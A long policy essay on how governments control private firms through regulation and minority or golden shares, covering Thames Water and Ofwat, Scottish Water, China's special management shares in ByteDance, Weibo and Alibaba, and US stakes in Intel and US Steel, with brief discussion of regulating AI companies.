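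Ofwat reviews prices every five years. Under the system that Britain adopted for its privatised utilities in the 1980s, a company that spends less than its allowance keeps some or all of the saving until the next review. This gives the company a stronger reason to be efficient than the American formula does, but also a reason to postpone repairs whose absence nobody will notice for years. Hart and colleagues predict much the same behaviour from a private owner whose contract does not specify quality.

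Ofwat did little to limit borrowing. It based the permitted return on an imaginary company with a moderate amount of debt, so owners who borrowed more could keep the benefit of cheaper finance. Thames Water, which serves London and much of southern England, owed £3.4 billion in 2006 and £10.8 billion by 2017. A group led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it for most of that time and took large dividends, although some of the borrowing paid for investment. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* explains that Ofwat had assumed owners would keep enough money in reserve. Ofwat also had no direct power to stop an unsuitable buyer from taking control.

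In the United States, Insull built a heavily indebted pyramid of holding companies on top of his regulated electricity firms. Its collapse in 1932 should have been a warning. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency the power to approve such companies' borrowing and simplify their structure. Regulators can therefore control a private utility's finances if legislators give them the authority.

Ofwat also had trouble judging how much maintenance the companies needed. An industry-wide revaluation in 2008 implied that pipes and treatment works were wearing out faster than customers were paying to replace them. Ofwat was not satisfied with the evidence and made adjustments for only some companies. In its 2024 review, Ofwat rejected the evidence behind Thames Water's request for more maintenance money and cut the company's allowance by £141 million for submitting an inadequate plan, even though Thames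 ranked worst on Ofwat's own measures of asset health.

Environmental checks were weak too. Companies reported completing 8,780 environmental improvements under the 2019 price review, but the Environment Agency had inspected the sites of only 1 per cent. Ofwat imposed a £126 million penalty on Southern Water in 2019 for failures at its sewage works and for deliberately misreporting its performance. In 2024 storm overflows released untreated sewage into England's rivers and seas for about 3.6 million hours.

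The companies did better where regulators could measure the result. Tap water is far easier to test than the condition of a buried pipe, and in 2023, 99.97 per cent of drinking-water samples in England met the legal standard. Leakage has fallen by 43 per cent since privatisation, according to an Ofwat statement on WiredGov.

Water customers are now paying for the delay. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) says Ofwat approved £104 billion of funding for the five years to 2030. The average bill in England and Wales rose by 26 per cent in 2025–26, to £603.

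### Thames Water and the limits of a licence

Thames Water's shareholders refused to invest more money in 2024 and wrote off their stake. By 30 September 2026 the company's debt had reached £19.81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026).

America's nuclear regulator could shut Peach Bottom because other power stations could supply its customers, but nobody can shut Thames Water, whose 16 million customers have no other supplier. Ofwat can fine the company, but fines leave it less money for repairs, which leads to more fines. The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), a summary of a report by MPs, forecasts more than £900 million in penalties over five years.

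The law allows a temporary state takeover, called special administration. A court appoints an administrator, who keeps the water running while looking for new owners. But the conditions for using it are so vague that ministers would risk a legal battle by relying on poor performance alone. The committee concluded that only insolvency was a credible trigger. It wanted clearer conditions, and urged the government to reject a rescue by Thames Water's creditors, a group of more than 100 funds and other lenders.

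Thames Water's creditors improved their offer on 1 December 2026. They would invest £3.5 billion, write off £6.4 billion of debt and give the government a golden share, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). The golden share, which they had proposed partly to avoid public ownership, would let ministers attend shareholder meetings and enforce the new owners' promises. Ofwat was still reviewing the plan that week. Wraight (2026) reported in *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn* that the creditors had also agreed to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing in January.

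The creditors called the golden share the first of its kind in the water industry, but only its particular powers are new, because the government held a golden share until 1995. The new share may add little, because Ofwat can already make a company's promises binding by writing them into its licence. A veto over dividends or new borrowing would be more useful.

### Whether the owner or the regulator was at fault

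In 2024 the government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the water industry. His Independent Water Commission concluded in July 2025 that the ownership model did not appear to be the most important influence on performance, and that customers needed strong regulation under any owner. It proposed replacing Ofwat with a single water regulator that would know each company well and rely less on statistical comparisons. The government agreed to abolish Ofwat.

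The commission's evidence on ownership has a serious gap, because its terms of reference excluded any change of ownership that needed public money. The People's Commission on the Water Sector (2025), a rival inquiry, objected that this left out other ways to provide water. In their *Water Commission Interim Report Analysis* (2025), River Action and Surfers Against Sewage doubted that more regulation would be enough under the existing owners.

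Unlike England, Scotland kept its water in public hands, and it merged three regional authorities into Scottish Water in 2002. UNISON Scotland's *Scottish Water* (2026), a trade union's report, states that between 2002 and 2021 the company invested 35 per cent more per household than the average English company, while its charges were among the lowest in Britain. Interest made up 8 per cent of its customers' bills, compared with over 35 per cent in England. Scottish Water pays no dividends to private shareholders and borrows from the Scottish government.

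The union also contrasts the health of Scottish and English rivers, but a wider comparison gives less support to public ownership.

| Country | Usual provider of water services | Water bodies in good condition |
|---|---|---|
| England | Private companies | 16% (2019) |
| Wales | Mainly a non-profit company | 30% (2024) |
| Scotland | State-owned company | 66% (2020) |
| Germany | Mainly local public bodies | 9% (2022) |
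| Netherlands | Public bodies | 0% (2010) |

The percentages come from the Independent Water Commission. They are not strictly comparable, because the Scottish percentage includes groundwater while the English one covers only surface water. The Commission also notes that England has 438 people per square kilometre and Scotland only 70. Farming also pollutes rivers, regardless of who owns the sewers.

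Scottish Water's improvement over time is better evidence, and it supports Cunliffe. Scottish Water says it was the worst-performing water company in the United Kingdom in 2002 and is now one of the best. The state owned it throughout, but the merger took place, its funding changed and a new regulator made it match the efficiency of English companies. UNISON dislikes that regulator's methods, but they make it hard to credit public ownership alone for the results.

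Public ownership did not prevent underinvestment either. Scottish planners found that planned spending had been covering only 40 per cent of what was needed to replace worn-out assets. UNISON reports that concern about the cost of living stopped planned price rises in 2022–23 and 2023–24, which slowed investment and drained Scottish Water's reserves. Charges then rose by 8.8, 9.9 and 8.7 per cent in successive years. The Scottish regulator faced a scandal in 2023 over its spending, including £77,000 on a Harvard course, and its chief executive resigned.

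Ofwat and the Environment Agency could have prevented much of the English failure with better powers and more inspections. But private owners had strong reasons to exploit each gap in regulation, and regulators took decades to close some of them. Scotland avoided the worst of the debt because no shareholder could profit from it. This is a good argument for public ownership of water when a government doubts it can supervise complicated companies.

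Cunliffe's remedy also moves towards semi-nationalisation, because it would give the new regulator some of an owner's powers. The regulator could block a change of owner and give orders to parent companies, though the commission wanted legal limits on both powers.

### AI companies as utilities

Some American lawyers want to apply utility law to AI. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed in 2023 that companies that control important parts of the industry, such as cloud computing and the most capable models, should have to serve customers on equal terms. Their proposal would also bar some companies from owning businesses that compete with their customers. Such rules address the fear that a few firms will decide who can use a technology that everyone needs.

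Price control seems unnecessary for AI companies for now, because a dissatisfied customer can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, or run an open-weight model. But the telephone industry also had many competitors in 1907, and the high cost of training could leave only a few AI developers. The supply of advanced chips is already more concentrated than the supply of models.

The speed of change is a bigger problem for price regulation. Ofwat estimates the cost of water pipes every five years, and struggles to do so even though the pipes last for decades. AI developers release new models every few months and replace their chips within several years. A permitted return on capital could also make over-investment worse, since a company would earn more by building another data centre than by finding a way to train the same model with fewer chips.

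A water company cannot move its pipes, whereas people can use an AI model from another country over the internet. If American regulators made domestic models expensive or restrictive, some customers would turn to foreign ones. Regulators would have more control over data centres, which stay in one place, and over companies that want to sell to large domestic customers.

Utility law also has a different purpose from most proposals for AI safety. A water company must normally serve everyone who pays, while an AI developer should sometimes refuse, such as when a customer wants help with a biological weapon. Legislators could exempt such requests from a duty to serve, but they would still need separate rules on which models are safe to release.

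Special administration may be the part of utility law best suited to AI. If hospitals came to depend on one company's models and the company went bankrupt, an administrator could keep the service running while looking for a buyer. Thames Water's case suggests that legislators should define the conditions for such a takeover before anyone needs it.

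## China's one per cent shares in internet companies

Since 2015 Chinese state bodies have often bought stakes of about 1 per cent in private news and internet companies. These stakes, officially called "special management shares", are the clearest case of a state buying a small stake to regulate a company. They have given officials much more power than the golden share offered by Thames Water's creditors, which would let British ministers attend shareholder meetings. Chinese officials have gained a say over who edits some of the country's most popular apps.

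The idea began as a way to reduce the state's role. A 2013 reform programme proposed that the state could give up majority holdings and keep a small share with special rights, much as Britain did when it sold British Aerospace. Sayari (2026), a supplier of corporate data, thinks President Xi Jinping probably wanted media companies to grow with private and foreign money while the Communist Party kept some influence over them. As Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent became powerful, officials instead used such shares to give the state a role in private companies.

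### What the state buys

The buyer of these shares is often a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and licenses online services. It usually buys into a Chinese subsidiary that holds the operating licences, not the parent company in which foreigners invest. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state buyers to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content.

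Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, described how such a shareholding works in a draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so four employees hold 99 per cent of the licensed subsidiary, Weimeng. They have signed over their votes and almost all the profits to the parent. The state-linked buyer holds the other 1 per cent and has signed no such contract, so Weibo cannot vote those shares or require their sale.

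| Company | Date | Price of 1% | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | 10.7 million yuan | One of three directors; veto over some content decisions and some future fundraising |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | 2 million yuan | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief; control of who chairs a content safety committee |
| Kuaishou | 2022 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Alibaba | 4 January 2023 | Not reported | Unclear, though the subsidiary appointed a new director as part of the deal |

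The Financial Times reported the ByteDance terms from company documents it had obtained, and the NZ Herald republished the report. Three state bodies bought the share through a joint company and nominated Wu Shugang as a director of the subsidiary. Wu is a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. He has a say in the subsidiary's strategy, investments, mergers and use of profits, and a vote on its three top executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but nobody can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief without his approval. The editor-in-chief is effectively the chief censor of the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao.

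The state paid only about $300,000 for its stake in the subsidiary of ByteDance, one of the world's most valuable private companies. The subsidiary raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan at the time of the sale, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, so the state paid exactly 1 per cent of the registered capital and apparently nothing extra for the value of the business.

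The Alibaba share is in its subsidiary Guangzhou Lujiao. People involved said the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser. The subsidiary's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, but nobody has confirmed that they are the same person. Tencent was still negotiating when The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) appeared, and hoped to sell its share to a state body from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund.

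Sayari points out that Chinese company records list the shareholder but not its special rights, so outsiders cannot easily find out how many such shares exist. The date of the ByteDance deal is also uncertain. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that the two sides agreed to the deal in late 2019 and registered it only in 2021.

### Milhaupt and Zheng on ownership

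Several years before these purchases, the American law professors Milhaupt and Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that shareholdings are a poor guide to state control in China. They wrote that the state has less control over the companies it owns than its shares suggest, and more over private ones.

They point out that the government owned the largest state companies but collected no dividends from them between 1994 and 2007. It later began to collect some, but in 2012 it returned more than 92 per cent of the money to the companies as subsidies. In March 2010 it ordered 78 state companies to leave the property business, and fewer than a quarter had done so almost three years later. When the government did get its way, it usually acted as a regulator. In 2013 it wanted two state-owned makers of expensive liquor to stop fixing their distributors' prices. The price regulator summoned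 the executives, instead of going through the companies' boards, and warned them that they were breaking competition law, as it might have done with a private company.

Private companies relied on the state for loans, subsidies and protection. The carmaker Geely received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half of its net profit. Officials also gave private companies orders that had no clear basis in law. In 2010 the price regulator told cooking-oil producers to freeze their prices for four months. The producers obeyed, although the regulator had no legal power to set cooking-oil prices. In 2009 a state steelmaker took over 67 per cent of a private rival, Rizhao Steel, under a provincial plan that Rizhao's owner had fought.

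Milhaupt and Zheng also found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies, and of eight of its ten largest internet companies, belonged or had belonged to official bodies such as the People's Congresses. This is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because these bodies have little power and the party may invite people who are already successful. Milhaupt and Zheng accept that membership is largely symbolic, but think it helps entrepreneurs build useful connections.

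They explain the whole pattern as a broad form of regulatory capture, in which companies of every kind prosper by aligning themselves with officials, who in return give them loans, subsidies and protection from competition. They admit that their evidence of weak control over state companies is circumstantial, and do not claim that ownership is irrelevant.

If they are right, the votes attached to a 1 per cent share cannot explain much of its power. The government owned the 78 companies outright and still could not get most of them to leave the property business. Wu Shugang's influence at ByteDance probably comes more from his connection with the agency that regulates its apps than from the votes.

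### What a board seat adds to a licence

The CAC already had strong powers over online news. Since June 2017 any website or app that publishes or reposts news, or lets others spread it, has needed a licence. The company must censor its own content, and the regulator can fine it, suspend its service or revoke its licence. Licences also expire. Weibo's 2025 annual report, which still lists the state-linked 1 per cent stake, shows that Weimeng's current news licence runs from July 2025 to July 2028.

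Under other rules, a company needs a security assessment before it sends the personal information of more than a million people abroad, and must file its overseas share sales with the securities regulator. The Communist Party also had 1.6 million branches inside private companies by 2023, according to official figures cited by the researcher von Carnap. These branches check that the company follows the rules and that employees are loyal, and sometimes influence executives' decisions.

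A board seat adds to these powers by letting the regulator learn of plans before the company carries them out and influence a single decision without threatening the whole business. Replacing Douyin's editor for being too permissive, for example, would attract little attention, while suspending the app would anger hundreds of millions of users.

A licensing rule could achieve much of this. The 2017 rules already require the chief editor to be a Chinese citizen, and the CAC could presumably also require its own approval of the appointment. But it would have to publish that rule and apply it to every company, whereas it can negotiate a share privately and on different terms each time. The rights that come with the shares also extend beyond content. Weibo's minority shareholder, for example, can veto some fundraising.

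Companies had their own reason to accept the state as a shareholder. Chinese law bars businesses without state capital from gathering and reporting news, so platforms depend on material from state-controlled media. The media scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues, in an essay summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), that platforms let the state make some decisions in exchange for this news. They had little freedom to refuse, since doing so could have made it difficult to stay in business.

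### What happened to the companies afterwards

Good evidence on the effects is scarce. Wu's essay, the main academic account, interprets the arrangement but does not measure its results. A convincing study would compare, for example, how much a platform's post deletions changed after the sale with the change at similar platforms that had sold no share. This would be difficult because company records do not show which shares carry special rights, and the state has sought shares in most of the companies that would be obvious comparisons. Lin and colleagues' study of Chinese apps comes closest to this, but it did not separate these shares from ordinary small holdings.

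The timing of the sales also makes their effects hard to isolate. A student paper published by GW Law describes the shares as a replacement for fines and sanctions. Regulators took the Alibaba share as their long campaign against technology companies was easing, which fits that description, but Weibo sold its share in April 2020, before the campaign began.

The best-documented consequence of the shares is political trouble abroad. The ByteDance deal gave the Chinese government no stake in TikTok (Euronews, 2021). But when TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, denied in Congress in March 2023 that the Communist Party controlled the app, a congressman cited the golden share in reply (The Wire China, 2023). ByteDance had already taken its name off the subsidiary, partly to distance Wu Shugang from its foreign products. Angela Xiao Wu concludes that the shares have limited what Chinese platforms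 can gain from global markets. The shares gave the state control of content at home for almost no money, but they also made the companies less trusted overseas.

### Chinese AI companies in 2026

State money is common in Chinese technology. State-linked investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 per cent a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). Zhipu, a leading developer of AI models, took money from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in early 2025. Such investments may be meant mainly to attract jobs and industry, and no public evidence shows that they carry the rights Wu has at ByteDance.

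DeepSeek is an example of a Chinese developer that can raise a lot of money and remain under its founder's control. In June, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, would lead the funding round himself and so keep control of the company. By October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). ByteDance and Alibaba also develop leading models, but the state bought its known shares in them to control video, news and web browsing.

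The CAC controls AI models mainly through registration. Since August 2023, a company has had to file a generative AI service with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's local office, which can run further tests before the national office decides.

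Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. Many of the risks are political, such as content that threatens national unity, while others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. If a company builds an app on a model that another company has already filed, it goes through a simpler registration.

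This filing requirement is close to licensing, and it doesn't depend on the state holding shares. It applies only to services for the Chinese public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing it.

Because the government already has such tools, The Cairo Review calls its approach steering and expects no seizure under normal conditions. A takeover could also drive away the engineers and slow the work that make a laboratory valuable. The essay lists five developments that might change this:

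- an indispensable company resists the government's guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- a war or sanctions crisis threatens access to computing power
- American companies reach a dangerous capability while China depends on private firms with other priorities
- Chinese companies move too much of their computing or ownership abroad

Even then, it predicts that tighter licensing and compulsory government access will come first. The argument about engineers is persuasive, but the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because almost any measure short of a formal takeover would count as steering. The essay also says there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the military. The US government disagrees, and in January 2025 it put Zhipu on its export blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces.

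### A cheap instrument or a state above the law

Special management shares can look like unusually efficient regulation. The state paid a few million yuan for influence over the decisions it cared about most, and left private managers to run the rest of the business. The ByteDance bylaws also specify what the state's director may do, which makes his powers clearer than those of an official who summons executives to an "interview". In Hart and colleagues' terms, the state acquired a small part of the owner's residual control and avoided the cost of running the company.

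But the bylaws limit only the director. If the other two directors outvote him, the CAC can still threaten the company's licence, and no independent court is likely to stop it. On this reading, the share is a sign that the law does not bind the state, because a company cannot rely on keeping control of the decisions its bylaws leave to it.

The second reading explains why the shares were so cheap. ByteDance is unlikely to have sold a board seat and a veto over its chief censor for $300,000 if it could safely have refused. A government that copied the arrangement under the rule of law would probably have to pay far more or pass a statute, since a company could ask a court to stop a regulator from requiring it to sell a share in order to hold a licence.

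## The shares the US government has taken in companies since 2025

The second Trump administration has made shareholdings in companies a regular part of industrial policy. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) notes that from the 1950s, earlier US governments had typically taken shares in rescues and planned to sell them once the crisis passed. Chinese officials obtained a board seat and a veto over the choice of chief censor with a 1 per cent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary. The US government got neither with its largest recent shareholding, about a tenth of Intel.

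### Thirty deals, some of them only outlines

The most complete public list is *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. By July 2026 it listed thirty deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, in which the government took shares or similar rights. The Commerce Department had announced seventeen, the Defense Department seven and the Development Finance Corporation, a federal bank for investment abroad, six. The Energy Department had taken part in two. The agency figures add up to 32, probably because agencies shared some deals.

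Intel accounts for a third of the money. Many of the other companies mine or process minerals that the United States mostly buys from China. CFR's *How the Government Invests* earlier counted sixteen deals, nine of them in critical minerals.

The list of deals includes both signed contracts and announcements. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, points out that in a single week the Commerce Department announced nine deals with quantum computing companies that were closer to outlines of terms than to finished agreements. Nearly a third of the deals on the list could therefore still change or fall through. The agreements with Intel and US Steel are both in force, but their designs are almost opposite.

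### Intel: a tenth of the company and no seat on the board

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. Congress had passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to grant Intel up to $7.8 billion as the company reached milestones in building and modernising factories in four states. A separate programme, Secure Enclave, was to pay Intel about $3.2 billion to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies.

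On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to release the remaining $5.7 billion of the factory grant early and to keep paying for Secure Enclave. In return, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company would issue 433.3 million new shares at an average price of $20.47. About 275 million were for the factory money, and the other 159 million went into escrow. The Commerce Department receives the escrowed shares as Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments. If some of those payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the department gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them and Intel cancels the rest.

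The Commerce Department must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against any others. It may vote freely when a proposal would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to keep the agreement, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception could apply to many proposals, such as a merger with a foreign company. The department could not sell shares for a year, and after that may sell them only in offerings to a wide group of investors. Intel (2025) described the holding as passive, with no seat on the board and no right to information.

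The department also received warrants, which give it the option to buy 240.5 million new shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the company sold new shares to investors at $95 that August. At that price, the right to buy at $20 would have been worth about $18 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants are the closest thing in the deal to a veto, because they discourage Intel from selling its factories.

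The government may have less control over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had when it only gave grants. Under the grant agreement, the Commerce Department could suspend payments if Intel missed its deadlines. The new agreement treated Intel's obligations under the grant as discharged, as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. If Intel now delays a factory in Ohio, the department cannot use its shares to object.

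### US Steel: a veto with almost no money in it

Nippon Steel offered to buy US Steel in December 2023. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security, could not agree on how to deal with the risks it saw, and President Biden blocked the purchase. President Trump reopened the review and approved the deal in June 2025, on condition that the government received a golden share.

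The security agreement itself is secret, but the companies published a summary of the government's rights. It may appoint one director, and the company needs its consent to:

- reduce Nippon Steel's promised investment of $11 billion
- move the headquarters from Pittsburgh or the company out of the United States
- change the company's name
- transfer jobs abroad
- buy certain competing businesses
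- close or idle existing plants, with some exceptions

The share has no time limit and pays no dividend. PublicSource reported that Trump, or someone he chooses, controls it while he is president, and that the Treasury and Commerce departments will control it under any other president. In a letter to the company that November, Trump (2025) gave the vetoes to William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce official, and made David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, the government's director.

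The best-documented use of the golden share came in September 2025, three months after the takeover. US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people, and then reversed the decision. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) attributes the reversal to Trump's use of the share. The White House, quoted in Transport Topics, said it had intervened "with the threat" of using it. The government may therefore have secured the reversal without issuing a formal veto.

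| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share of the equity | 9.9% at the time of the deal | None |
| What the government gave | $8.9 billion that it had promised as grants | Permission for a foreign takeover |
| Seat on the board | None | One director |
| Voting power | Must usually support the board | Consent needed for listed decisions |
| Power to stop a plant closure | None | Yes |

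The larger stake gives the government less control than its share in US Steel does. At US Steel, the government exchanged a regulator's power to block a takeover, which it could normally use only once, for a veto that lasts as long as the company does.

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, defends the exchange. Security agreements usually set fixed limits on what a company may do, whereas a golden share lets the company argue its case each time and lets the government respond to changing conditions. This is the argument from residual control. But the government can also use that freedom to favour a politically useful plant, and the company has no published standard for predicting the government's decision. A veto also does not make a plant profitable or create demand for its steel.

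### MP Materials and Westinghouse

In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only American mine for rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The department's shares and warrants will give it about 15 per cent of the company. The department also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's rare earths and promised to buy all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. These promises probably do more than the shares to get the factory built, because they protect the company if Chinese producers cut their prices. The shares let taxpayers recover a small part of the cost of the guarantees.

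The Westinghouse deal of October 2025 gives the government a claim on future profits instead of initial shares. The government agreed to help arrange financing, land and permits for $80 billion of new reactors. If the company's value passes $30 billion, the government can force it to list on the stock market, and the government has an option to buy a fifth of the company on favourable terms. The government stands to profit from a reactor designer while its own regulator decides whether the reactors are safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, though it had no share of the profits.

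### Which laws allow the stakes

Harrell, a lawyer who worked in Biden's White House, concludes that the government has a plausible legal basis for most of these deals, although few of the laws mention shares.

The Commerce Department relies on the CHIPS Act as its authority for taking shares in Intel. The Act provides for grants and loans, and neither permits nor forbids taking shares in return. A related provision lets the department make contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. During the 2022 funding debate, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring the department to take shares or warrants from companies that received grants, but the Senate never adopted it. That does not settle whether the department may take shares, because the Senate only declined to require them.

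The Defense Department appears to have used Title III of the Defense Production Act to take its stake in MP Materials. The government may use that title "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but it cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. The golden share in US Steel rests on another part of the same Act, which lets the foreign investment committee impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk. According to the Harvard Law Review article, this basis is solid because courts cannot review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. Enforcement may be harder, since Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, cited in the article, thinks the government has relatively weak options if the company disobeys.

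Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority to buy shares. In 2018 Congress let it buy minority stakes, mainly to support development abroad, and has since broadened that power and raised the corporation's investment limit from $60 billion to $205 billion. The Energy Department has no explicit authority to buy shares. CFR's *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* says the administration uses various supply chain laws to justify the department's stakes, and that switching from grants to shares is potentially illegal.

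Two broader rules could limit all of these agencies. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 forbids an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically allows it. The government can reply that Intel remains an ordinary company in which it holds a minority of the shares. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress must speak clearly when it gives officials a power of great economic or political importance. The power to become a large shareholder in private industry might qualify.

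### The lawsuit over Intel

In August 2025, Harrell wondered who would sue, since a company that had agreed to a deal was unlikely to challenge it. He thought one of its shareholders might. In March 2026, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in a Delaware state court on Intel's behalf, asking the court to cancel the government's shares.

In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company, and that it has not done so in the CHIPS Act or any other law. He also claims that Intel received nothing meaningful in return, because the government only paid what it already owed. He accuses Intel's directors of giving in to threats and of benefiting personally, since the government must now vote for them. He adds that Intel's law firm had promised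 $100 million of free legal work to causes the government supported.

The evidence of pressure is strong. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him at the White House four days later. WIRED found Intel's notes of a later call in the court documents. In them, Shapiro, the lawyer who now sits on US Steel's board, warns against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, also quotes board minutes in which the proposed terms were described as unattractive. The board approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the directors did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

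Paisner's claim that Intel received nothing is weaker. Trump boasted that he had paid "zero" for shares worth about $11 billion, but Intel had not yet earned all of the grant. By late June 2025 it had received $2.2 billion and claimed another $850 million for completed work. Most of the remaining money depended on future construction, and Intel had just announced that it was slowing work in Ohio. Getting the money early and with fewer conditions was therefore worth something to Intel, even if less than the shares.

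The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Justia's record of the court filings, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), shows that the department and Intel asked Judge Richard Andrews on 21 May to dismiss the case. A hearing is due on 10 December 2026. The judge could dismiss the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the CHIPS Act permits the government to take shares.

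### Whether companies have changed what they do

Granite City is the clearest case of a company changing its plans because of the government's special rights. The government could have got this result without the golden share. The security agreement already requires US Steel to maintain its production capacity in the United States, and it could also have banned the closure of named plants. The golden share let officials decide about a particular plant when the question arose.

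An effect of the government's votes is much harder to find at Intel. The company has recovered. Nvidia agreed within weeks of the deal to invest $5 billion, according to CTech, and Intel raised about $23 billion from its share sale in August 2026. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the government's stake may have helped attract private money. If so, investors were probably responding to the government's support for Intel, since the government had almost no say in how the company was run.

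The most striking use of state power over Intel came before the government owned any shares, when Trump threatened Tan's job and officials controlled grants that the company needed. The government would keep its other powers over Intel if it sold its stake. Intel warned its shareholders that these powers, which come from laws and regulations, were substantial.

Intel could also lose business abroad because of state ownership, as ByteDance did. Intel earned 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and told investors that having the government as a large shareholder might expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. It also feared that other governments would start asking for shares in return for their grants.

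### Favours and conflicts of interest

The government now owns part of Intel while setting export controls for the whole chip industry. CSIS describes this conflict of interest as a risk, but gives no example of an agency sparing a company that the government partly owned. The best-documented favour to Intel was in the share purchase deal, when the Commerce Department released the company from most of the conditions on its factory grant.

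Officials also appear to have offered Intel commercial help. Shapiro told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The timing of Nvidia's investment does not prove that officials asked for it, but Nvidia had reasons to please them. It needs permission to sell certain chips to China and gives the government part of the revenue from those sales.

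The US government has a small stake in Intel and no control over it. In their study of Chinese app developers, Lin and colleagues found the worst results under similar terms. The study covered a different country and kind of rule, so it is a reason to watch Intel's regulators closely but not proof that they have been lenient.

The president's own investments create a second conflict of interest. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had helped push up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. But a president who can threaten or help a company should not have money in it.

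### Poor public accounts

The government publishes no single list of its holdings. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their stakes "in different ways", depending on the law each stake was taken under. Listed companies such as Intel have to disclose important contracts to investors, but private ones such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements make no such disclosures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what rights the government has in many of the companies, or whether it has used those rights.

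Budget rules also make the returns hard to follow. They generally count a share purchase as spending and make little provision for showing what the shares are worth later. When Intel's share price rose, no budget document showed the gain.

The government kept better accounts when it rescued banks and carmakers after 2008. Congress created an oversight panel and a special inspector general for the rescue programme. The inspector general reported every quarter, and GAO audited the programme. Even then, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what companies did with the money. The deals since 2025 have no comparable system, although Congress could require one without the government selling any shares.

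### The taxpayers' gains

Supporters of the stakes argue that taxpayers who bear the risk of backing a company should share in its success. CSIS cites an Energy Department loan programme that supported both Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and the carmaker Tesla. Taxpayers lost money on Solyndra but did not share in Tesla's later growth. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called the Intel stake a "down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", an idea since revived in proposals for AI companies.

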